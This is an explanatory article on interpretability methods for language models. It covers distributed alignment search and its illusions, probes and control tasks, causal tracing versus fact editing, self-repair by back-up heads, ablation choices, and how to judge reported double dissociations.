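The developers of DAS objected to calling these results illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail as well. In the copying network, the direction of $h_3$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, which splits into $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ and a disconnected part that the output ignores, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Using only the first part gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

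But that number depends on the vector's length. Scaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to length one, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction passes this version of the test too, because the output of this small network reads only one direction, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that one. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output matrix reads 768 dimensions, the test gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

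Wu and colleagues argue more generally that real activations also vary in directions that later computation ignores. A faithful direction will usually overlap with some of these, so a disconnected part isn't suspicious in itself. This seems right, so the size of the loss matters. The residual-stream direction lost about a tenth of its effect, and the MLP direction lost more than two-thirds.

They also considered the MLP result too weak to need an explanation. The patch changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task more than 90% of the time. They pointed out that a patch can halve a logit difference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which hardly matters. But the original logit difference here was about 3.5, so a 47% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter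 even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the factual experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. An algorithm that always returns the donor's answer would fit such data perfectly, so the direction is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues call for training each direction on many examples and testing it on different ones.

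The remaining disagreement is partly about how to describe the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the copying network makes the misleading direction play the role of $h_3$. Similarly, one could say that the MLP in GPT-2 contains two position signals that cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. They consider this unlikely, because the same would have to be true of many MLPs, even ones with random weights. On either description, patching the whole MLP shows that it doesn't normally pass the position on to the name movers. A claim about routing usually needs to establish whether a component normally passes information on.

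### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only allows rotations, but a model might encode a variable in a more complicated way. A more flexible map between the activation and the algorithm's variables could capture such an encoding. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without any restriction on the map, a perfect match gives no information about the network.

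Their theorem covers any network that solves the task and any algorithm for it. It assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activation for each possible output. The network must also be large enough to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions, some map makes the network respond to every swap of variables exactly as the algorithm predicts.

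If each prompt produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the prompt from its activation and compute the value of any variable itself. After the swap, the map can choose an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used invertible neural networks as the maps and tested them on the indirect-object task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the repeated name came first or second. The maps reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was trained, and their accuracy rose roughly with the model's ability to do the task.

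Flexible maps can also hide where a variable is. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, rotations found the intermediate results much less reliably in the third layer than in the first two. Flexible maps showed no such difference.

Allowing only rotations, with a small subspace chosen in advance, avoids the problem raised by the theorem. But a failed search then doesn't show that the variable is absent. The carry in Llama-3.1 could still be there in a form that no rotation can isolate. A researcher using a more flexible map can also apply it to an untrained copy of the model and count only the difference in accuracy as evidence. Testing on new prompts of the same kind isn't enough, because the maps that succeeded on untrained models also passed that test.

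Rotations don't prevent the dormant-pathway problem either, since Makelov and colleagues found their misleading directions with DAS. An untrained copy of the whole model might not reveal the problem, because the dormant pathway relies on trained components before and after the MLP. Randomising only the component under study is a better control. Finding the direction in a second way that doesn't use the model's answers also helps. Makelov and colleagues calculated one of their two residual-stream directions from the name movers' attention scores alone, so its similarity to the direction found by DAS is evidence that DAS found something the name movers read.

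## Telling stored content from content that is read or passes through

A researcher can also look for a variable without changing the model's computation, by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict the variable from an activation. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the variable is decodable. This means that the activation contains enough information to work out the variable, but the model may never use that information.

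### What a probe can show

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and picks the class with the highest score. A probe can also be a small neural network, which may compute much of the answer itself. For example, a probe could identify each word from the activation and memorise that word's part of speech. The activation would then seem to encode parts of speech, even though it only encodes which word is present.

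Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. They gave every word a random tag in place of its real part of speech, and kept the tag the same wherever the word occurred. The language model (ELMo, from 2018) can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
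|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control does not measure the probe alone. It found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read from a model with random weights, so this accuracy also depends on how well the activation identifies words.

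Even a large difference doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed the decoded information and measured how much the model's word predictions suffered. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until no probe did better than guessing the most common class. Then they had the model predict words from the reduced activation. Its accuracy before the removal was 94%.

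| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The start of a phrase was easier to decode than grammatical relations, but removing it did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, though, because the procedure removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

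The researchers removed the information just before the output, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers even when the removal did not harm its predictions. When they masked the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing the starts or ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than the random removals did.

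High probe accuracy and strong patching effects can occur in different layers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects and gives its answer from a separate summary token. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the tokens at the objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching these tokens changed nothing. In the middle layers, the same tokens were much less decodable, yet patching one could change the count from 1 to 2. The summary token was already over 90% decodable in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing to it before then.

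A probe can also respond to different features from those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 9B by how closely they match a probe for truth and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that matched only the probe changed 6% but shifted the probe's reading about five times as much. Each set had the larger effect on one measure, as in a double dissociation, but the researchers had selected the features partly for these effects. When they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap in changed answers narrowed, to 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features.

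The size of a change in a readout is no better a measure of use. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patched three activations in one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. The patches moved a readout of a passage's language by nearly equal amounts, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

### A frozen writer and a trained reader

Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, trained a model to read its stored information without changing that information. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every token it has processed so that later tokens can attend to them. In the paper's terms, the "writer" produces these keys and values, and the "reader" answers a question. Both are the same network, but the reader has a small set of added weights, active only for the question and the answer. Training changes only these weights, so it can't add information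 to the stored keys and values.

In one of their tasks, the prompt lists what each box holds ("Box F has the needle"), then gives the instruction "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", and ends with "Box F contains:". The reader can attend to the swap line but not to the lines about the contents. The swap line doesn't mention any items, but the writer could attend to the earlier lines when it processed the swap, so the keys and values at the swap line may carry information about the items.

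In three models, the untrained reader named the right item in at most 6% of cases, while trained readers did so in 75% to 100%. Training on the same examples with every line visible never raised accuracy above 25% once the lines were hidden. The swap line therefore contained the information, but the models hardly used it to answer.

A second task, in code, shows what they do use it for. The recipient is a = 14, b = 18, c = 20, d = 11, followed by the operation a = b + 1, and the question is what a equals. Wu and Shomali replaced the operation line's keys and values with those from a donor.

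In one test, the donor had the same four values but the operation a = c + 1. With the transplant, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered 21, the recipient's c plus one, in 64.2% of cases, compared with 0.8% without it. It never gave this answer when the researchers also hid the line c = 20. The model thus uses the operation line to find another line and takes the number from there.

In the other test, the donor had b = 22 and the researchers hid all four lines with values, so the answer 23 could come only from the transplanted operation line. The untrained model answered 23 in 11.7% of cases, about 5 percentage points more than without a transplant. Three trained readers did so in 46.7%, 50.0% and 50.8% of cases, and their training had not weakened the effect in the first test. The contrast was smaller in Mistral-7B, where the untrained model gave the donor's answer in 19.2% of cases and the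 trained readers in 30.0% to 32.5%.

The trained readers show that the operation line does contain the value. Without them, the untrained model's results would be a single dissociation, and the simplest explanation would be that the line doesn't contain it. The untrained model did not use the value even as a fallback. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% to zero when the researchers hid only the line that gives b.

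### How one token can hold a value and serve as an address

Both effects depend mainly on the token "b" in a = b + 1, in layers 12 to 15 of 32. For the trained readers, transplanting this token alone worked as well as transplanting the whole line. In the untrained model, accuracy fell by 75 percentage points when the token was overwritten in these layers with its counterpart from a prompt about an unassigned variable.

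A likely explanation is that the model looks up b as soon as it processes the operation. Attention at this token reads from the line b = 18 and copies several things, including the variable's name, the line's position and the number. In later layers, the token's keys and values can carry all of them. When the model answers the question, its queries mainly match the parts that identify the line, and it takes the number from the line itself. That line is always available in ordinary text, so training may have done little to teach the model to turn the copied number into an answer.

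Wu and Shomali separated these parts with donors whose operand matched one line of the recipient by name, another by position and a third by value. Changing the name that the donor pointed to moved the answer to the matching line in 41% more cases, changing the position did so in 32% more, and changing the value in 13% more. The value therefore contributes to the address, but less than the name or position does.

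The trained readers use the value more than the untrained model does. Suppose the donor has b = 22 and the recipient has c = 22, with all lines visible. The trained readers answered 23 in 30% to 51% of cases, compared with only 2.5% for the untrained model. Hiding the line c = 22 lowered the trained readers' rate by 22 to 38 percentage points, so they had often used the value to find a matching line. Wu and Shomali write that the operation line addresses by value and not by name, which describes the trained readers but not the untrained model.

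### Does the trained reader compute the value anew?

The added weights contain 13.6 million parameters, so the reader might be computing the value instead of retrieving it. With the other lines hidden, it would still need information to compute from, and several controls show that this information comes from the operation line. In the code version of the swap task, trained readers got 61% to 69% of new examples right. Transplanting a swap line from a prompt with entirely different values reduced accuracy to between 1% and 4%. A reader that could see only a comment placed after the swap got 5.5% right, even though the comment could attend to more of the prompt than the swap line could.

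The objection is correct about part of the calculation. When the token "b" was transplanted from the donor with b = 22, readers that were asked for b answered 22 about half the time. So the token carries the operand, and the reader adds one when the question is about a, which means the sum need not exist anywhere before that step.

It is less clear how much work the reader does to extract the operand. Readers trained on values from 10 to 25 got at most 17% right when the answer was between 30 and 45, although changing only the other values in the prompt made little difference. With training on values from 10 to 99, accuracy rose to between 36% and 47% for answers from 30 to 45, but stayed below 3% for answers from 200 to 299. The readers seem to have learned to translate particular codes into particular numbers. Wu and Shomali acknowledge that they can't rule out new computation and have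 no control with matched capacity.

A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would help. If a reader could learn to answer with a random number assigned to each value as easily as with the correct answer, its success would show that the token identifies the value, but not that the token stores the value in a form close to an answer. For now, it makes sense to treat the trained reader as a powerful probe with restricted input.

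The preference for addresses may also be specific to such tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the Llama model without extra training scored 59.9% when it could attend to the options but not to the question, and 63.8% when it could attend to both. It scored 34.6% when the prompt had never contained the question. Here the options' keys and values carried information about the question, and the model used it.

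### Causal tracing and the editing mismatch

Researchers can wrongly conclude from a probe that a model uses certain information. They can also make the opposite error and conclude from a strong causal effect that a location stores the information. The best-known dispute about this second error began in 2022, when Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where GPT models store facts.

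Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activation at one location, usually across several neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

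$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, restored activation}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

On average, Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in early to middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They therefore chose such a layer for ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one weight matrix. Let $W$ be the matrix, $k$ the MLP's hidden values for the subject, and $v$ an output that makes the model give the new answer. The update, which Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, give in full, has the form

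$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,u^\top, \qquad u^\top k = 1,$$

so that $W'k = v$. This holds whatever $Wk$ was before, so the edit can succeed even if the layer never stored the fact.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing the usual layers with ROME still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

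That result has a partly trivial explanation, since ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing therefore had more left to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added comparatively more when the edit had to produce the right answer from a subject with noise added, as in tracing itself.

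Tracing can be read as finding where information passes. The noise removes the landmark's identity, so a restored activation can bring back "Seattle" either because it contains the city or because it identifies the Space Needle, which lets later layers look up the city. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where representations carry factual information, which is a different question from where to intervene.

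They also suggest that editing succeeds by overriding. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer might outweigh several others' contributions. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The two readings are compatible. Makelov and colleagues proposed a specific form of overriding, in which the edit works through a dormant pathway.

### What later work has added

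Successful edits turned out to be even weaker evidence of location than this dispute suggested. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. Adding a simple truthfulness direction worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when the researchers optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well. They then edited single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five gave results as good as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

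If editing overrides a fact, the old answer should be recoverable. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask to use on many different edits. It sets part of an edited weight matrix to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the weights and made the model prefer the old answer in 82% of ROME edits not used to train the mask, compared with 0.2% without it. Results for other models and for a related editing method ranged from 68% to 79%. One mask can't contain the answers to so many facts, so the old information must have survived.

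Holmov and colleagues argue that edits make later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal, which suppresses the original fact. Their result doesn't show where that fact survived. It could be in other layers or in $W'$ itself, because $W'$ is the old matrix $W$ plus a correction, and disabling the correction could restore what $W$ contributed.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovers old facts without changing the weights, by learning a signal and adding it through the prompt. The signal must not supply the answer itself, as with hints for patients who can't find a word.

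Benz and colleagues give single examples consistent with this. After they edited Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT2-XL, "Germany" became the top prediction at layer 24, while in the original model the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. They also found that tracing depends on wording, since it placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 12, 16 or 20 for three versions of the same statement.

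Localisation can still help with editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that look up a fact instead of those with the largest effect on the output. For facts about athletes, they chose the MLP layers where a probe for the athlete's sport rapidly became more accurate. For other facts, they used path patching to find the MLPs that feed into the components that extract the answer. Fine-tuning only these MLPs made the edits hold up better on multiple-choice questions. It also made the old facts harder to recover: when the model was retrained on half of them, it regained fewer of the rest. Editing at locations found by output-based tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Guo and colleagues think this is because tracing tends to pick out components that extract and format an answer, and editing those leaves the underlying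 information in place.

### Four claims and how to test them

A claim that a location "stores" something can mean any of four things, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variable is decodable | Train a probe on real labels and on random ones | Much higher accuracy on the real labels | Whether the model uses the variable |
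| The model uses it as an address | Patch the original model from a donor that points to another item, then hide that item | The answer switches to the recipient's item at the new address, and hiding the item removes the effect | Whether the address is a name, a position or something else |
| The model uses it as a value | Patch the original model from a donor with another value, and hide every other source | The model answers with the donor's value | Whether the value was computed there or copied from elsewhere |
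| The location is editable | Optimise edits there and at random locations of the same size | The chosen location does better, including on reworded and related questions | Whether the original fact was stored there |

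## Checking for back-up routes

A model may use a location even if removing it has only a small effect, because another part of the model may take over once the location is gone.

Chater gives an everyday example. Someone writes on a blackboard and picks fruit, standing up and using the right hand for both. Two injuries then have opposite effects:

| Injury | Writing on the blackboard | Picking fruit |
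|---|---|---|
| Right hand | Fails, because the left hand can't write | Works, using the left hand |
| Legs | Works, sitting on a chair | Fails, because the person has to stand |

This is a perfect double dissociation, even though an uninjured person uses the legs and the right hand for both tasks. The pattern comes entirely from what can substitute for the injured part. Similarly, removing one attention head could harm only the first of two tasks, and removing another could harm only the second, even if the intact model uses both heads for both tasks.

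Interfering with the right hand without disabling it would give a different result. If nudging the hand changes which apple the person picks, the person was using that hand, even though they could have used the left one. Patching from a donor is a test of this kind.

### The back-up name movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching in the damaged model and found other heads that now wrote the name to the output. They called the eight strongest back-up name movers. In the intact model, four of these had closely resembled name movers, two had read and copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the repeated name.

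Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how back-up heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the back-up heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When they removed the name movers but held the back-up heads at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the back-up heads causes part of the recovery.

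The back-up heads therefore contribute a little even when the main heads are working normally. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that they also move names in some ordinary text, so "back-up" describes their role in this task, not a fixed function.

Removing the name movers' output takes away their direct contribution and also changes what the back-up heads output. Each back-up head still computes the same function, but its input no longer contains what the name movers wrote.

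### How much returns

This compensation, known as self-repair, is the difference between a component's direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when the researcher replaces the component's activation and holds everything else at its original value. The total effect is the change when later components can respond to the replacement. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

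McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the outputs of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that back-ups develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its back-ups must have another cause.

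Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several models running on general text. For many heads in later layers, the components after them partly compensated for the removal, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct token's logit was higher after the removal than before.

### Recovery without a second route

Self-repair can happen even when no other component supplies the answer. Suppose an early head adds 2 to a logit, and a later component subtracts 70% of whatever the head added, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6, although the head's direct effect is 2.

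GPT-2 small has two heads that read the same names as the name movers but lower those names' logits. They lower the logits less when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after that removal to these two heads, and finds that the back-up heads work by a different mechanism. Rushing and Nanda found similar behaviour in small sets of MLP neurons, and the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

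Normalisation can also hide a loss. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, and no other component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

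$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

The newest explanation is that nothing switches on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the intact value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each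 of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict, and fitted

$$\text{contribution} = c + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 components and negative for 52. When the slope is negative, a component's contribution grows in proportion to the loss of the main signal. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the formula, all with negative slopes. The back-up heads' rise from 0.57 to 1.68 would fit the formula with $c = 1.68$ and $\gamma = -1.11$ if removing the name movers corresponds to $\lambda = 0$.

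The fitted lines predicted intermediate values of $\lambda$ fairly well, but other smooth curves might too, and the evidence comes from only two tasks. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest. The mix of mechanisms therefore probably depends on the task and the components. If the proportional account is right, a researcher can find compensating components without removing anything, by varying a location within its normal range and looking for later components that move the opposite way.

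### A channel the model can do without

He and Wu built a case where removal is clearly misleading. In their main models, the broadcast was the only connection between the module that knows who holds each object and the module that knows where people are. They trained two further models with a second, direct connection between these modules, and switched the broadcast off in half of the training examples. The table shows how many of 512 questions each model then answered correctly:

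| Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Broadcast set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Second route set to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Both set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Broadcast taken from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Second route taken from another input | 240 | 304 |

Transplanting one message from a donor moved 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, which combines the donor's holder with the recipient's locations. Random changes of the same size did this in only 3 and 2 cases. Yet zeroing the broadcast made only 22 and 6 answers wrong, so someone who saw only that result and didn't know about the second route might conclude that the models hardly use the broadcast.

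Zeroing tests whether the model still works without the channel, while transplanting tests whether the channel's content affects the answer when both routes are working, so neither result can replace the other. The transplant probably understates how much the channel matters, because the second route still carries information about the recipient's own holder. Transplanting all three messages that the receiving module can read raised the counts to 158 and 211.

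Restoring the receiving module's original queries undid the effect of a transplant through the broadcast in nearly every case, but it also undid the effect of a transplant through the second route. This test therefore shows where the model uses the information, but identifying which route delivered it requires a separate transplant on each.

### Zeros, means and samples

The table also shows that the type of ablation matters. Resampling the broadcast, which means replacing it with one from another input, reduced the number of correct answers by 96 and 84, several times as much as zeroing it did. Training had included zero broadcasts, whereas a broadcast from another input may identify the wrong person. Resampling can therefore measure the harm done by false information as well as the loss of true information.

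The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use makes such differences visible. If a neuron has the value $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its opposite, inserting the value $v$ sets the signal to

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

Suppose the neuron's value is 5 for the true version and 3 for the false one. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement, far beyond a swap with the false one. For the false statement it gives $\lambda = 4$, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. Setting it to the mean, 4, gives $\lambda = 0$ for both. But for a pair with the values 4.4 and 4.2, inserting 4 gives $\lambda = -3$ for the first statement, so even the mean can overshoot when a pair differs only slightly. Inserting a value sampled from another true statement may leave the signal almost unchanged, while one from a false statement may reverse it.

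Zeroing a head also disturbs normalisation more than inserting its mean or resampling does. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it helped most. Zeroing the head reduced the normalisation divisor on all of these tokens, inserting the mean did so on 98.75%, and resampling did so on 90.66%. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites a similar argument for resampling, which is that zeros and means take a model too far from activations it could produce.

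A mean also depends on the texts used to compute it. In the indirect-object task, averaging over ordinary task sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for its answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

### Redundant and jointly necessary routes

Heimersheim and Nanda used a logical example to illustrate the difference between restoring and damaging. This difference also affects which routes an experiment finds. Suppose two heads, A and B, each copy "coin" to the output, and the model needs only one of them. Let $a$ be 1 if A's output is intact and 0 if it is corrupted, and define $b$ the same way for B. The model succeeds if $\max(a,b) = 1$. Suppose instead that A supplies the colour and B the size of "the large red box", and the model needs both to find the right box. It then succeeds only if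 $\min(a,b) = 1$.

| Experiment | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Damage A in an intact run | 1 → 1, misses A | 1 → 0, finds A |
| Damage A and B in an intact run | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Restore A in a damaged run | 0 → 1, finds A | 0 → 0, misses A |
| Restore A and B in a damaged run | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine damaging and restoring to classify connections. They count a connection as jointly necessary with others if only damaging finds it, as redundant if only restoring finds it, and as adding to the others' contributions if both do. This works only if the two experiments use comparable thresholds, since otherwise a connection of the third kind could pass one test and fail the other. They report that redundant connections typically link back-ups for the same function,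 while jointly necessary ones often link different functions.

Most automated searches for circuits work by damaging an intact run. If the model has two redundant routes, such a search can drop one and keep the other, and the resulting circuit will still perform the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of back-up heads as redundant routes too, but the table assumes that both heads carry the answer all the time. A dormant back-up's output contains little of the answer in an intact run. Copying that output into a damaged run therefore restores little, and removing it from an intact run does little damage, so patching in either direction can miss the back-up. Gong and colleagues prove a stronger result, that a perfectly dormant back-up and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and removal effects in the intact model. Telling them apart requires changing the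 component that the back-up stands in for.

### Patch, remove together, then hold fixed

It makes sense to patch before removing anything. If patching changes the answer to match the donor's content, and random changes of the same size don't, the location is in use even if removing it later has little effect. If the answer doesn't change, the location might still be a dormant back-up, or another route might be outweighing it.

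The next step is to remove the location together with its suspected back-ups. In He and Wu's first model, zeroing the broadcast cost 22 answers and zeroing the second route cost 1, but zeroing both cost 244. He and Wu knew where the second route was because they had built it. In an ordinary model, the researcher has to search for back-ups. Gong and colleagues do this by measuring each head's effect twice. Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits, $z_S$ the logits after removing the main heads $S$, and $u$ the candidate. Apart from a weighting by token probability, their score is the average over prompts of

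$$\lVert z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}} \rVert^2 - \lVert z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \rVert^2.$$

A head scores highly if removing it has a much larger effect once the main heads are gone. On the indirect-object task, this score ranked a known back-up above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the ranking doesn't just reflect how badly they had disrupted the model.

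Removing eleven heads together could harm almost any task, so the researcher should also, as controls, remove random groups of the same size and check the model on unrelated text. Even then, some back-ups may remain. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the logit differences. These were close when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets where they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, even though the circuit already included the back-up name movers.

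Finally, the researcher can hold later components at their intact values to measure the direct effect. Path patching does this for other attention heads, and Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation as well. In the earlier example, where a later component cancels 70% of what a head writes, removing the head causes a loss of 2 with that component frozen and 0.6 with it free to respond. A study should report both figures, because the first measures what the head writes and the second measures what the model loses without it.

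Freezing the name movers would hide the S-inhibition heads' role in routing information, just as freezing an attention pattern can hide an important cause. To study heads like these, the researcher should freeze only the suspected back-ups and the normalisation, and leave the name movers free to change.

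## Judging published double dissociations in language models

Several recent papers report double dissociations in language models, or look for one and fail to find it. Five questions help in judging them:

1. Do the effects cross in both directions? Each outcome should respond more to a different intervention.
2. Are the interventions matched in strength? One may simply disrupt the model more than the other.
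3. Do random controls fail? Random heads or directions of the same number and size shouldn't produce the pattern.
4. Could one shared mechanism give the same table? Two tasks may use the same parts to different degrees, or read one stored value in different ways.
5. Did the researchers test use as well as presence? A variable can be decodable, or a patch can work, without the model normally relying on either.

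The second question is less pressing when the results fully cross, because damage to a single shared resource can't produce that pattern. Matching matters most when only one outcome differs clearly.

### One router for paintings, beliefs and memories

A model given "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green" has to keep the cup's two colours separate. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) propose in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that it does this with a value slot, which holds a colour, and a router, which selects the context to read from. They used DAS to find a subspace that controls which colour the model gives.

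To find out whether different contexts share a router, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and patched the same subspace in prompts about beliefs, paintings or the past. The table shows how often the patch switched the answer:

| Model | Same kind of context | Other kinds | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
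| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

Random eight-dimensional subspaces switched 28% to 38% of answers. On the transfer index, this random rate is 0 and the rate for the same kind of context is 1. Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count 0.7 as a shared mechanism. All three models reached that threshold, but at least one training run fell short in Qwen and in Falcon3.

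The random controls are essential here because they succeed so often. In a related test of single directions in Qwen, a random direction switched 58% of answers. A direction calculated from the difference between average activations also switched 58%, which would have looked like a success without the random control. A learned direction switched 88%.

These results show sharing but not a dissociation. The evidence for separating the slot from the router comes from a companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their prompts, Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. At the token that carries the colour, a subspace trained to change the answer about Anna's belief was 89% to 95% as effective at changing the answer about reality. At the question, they found separate subspaces for belief and reality, and on each question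 the mismatched subspace had less than 30% of the matching subspace's effect.

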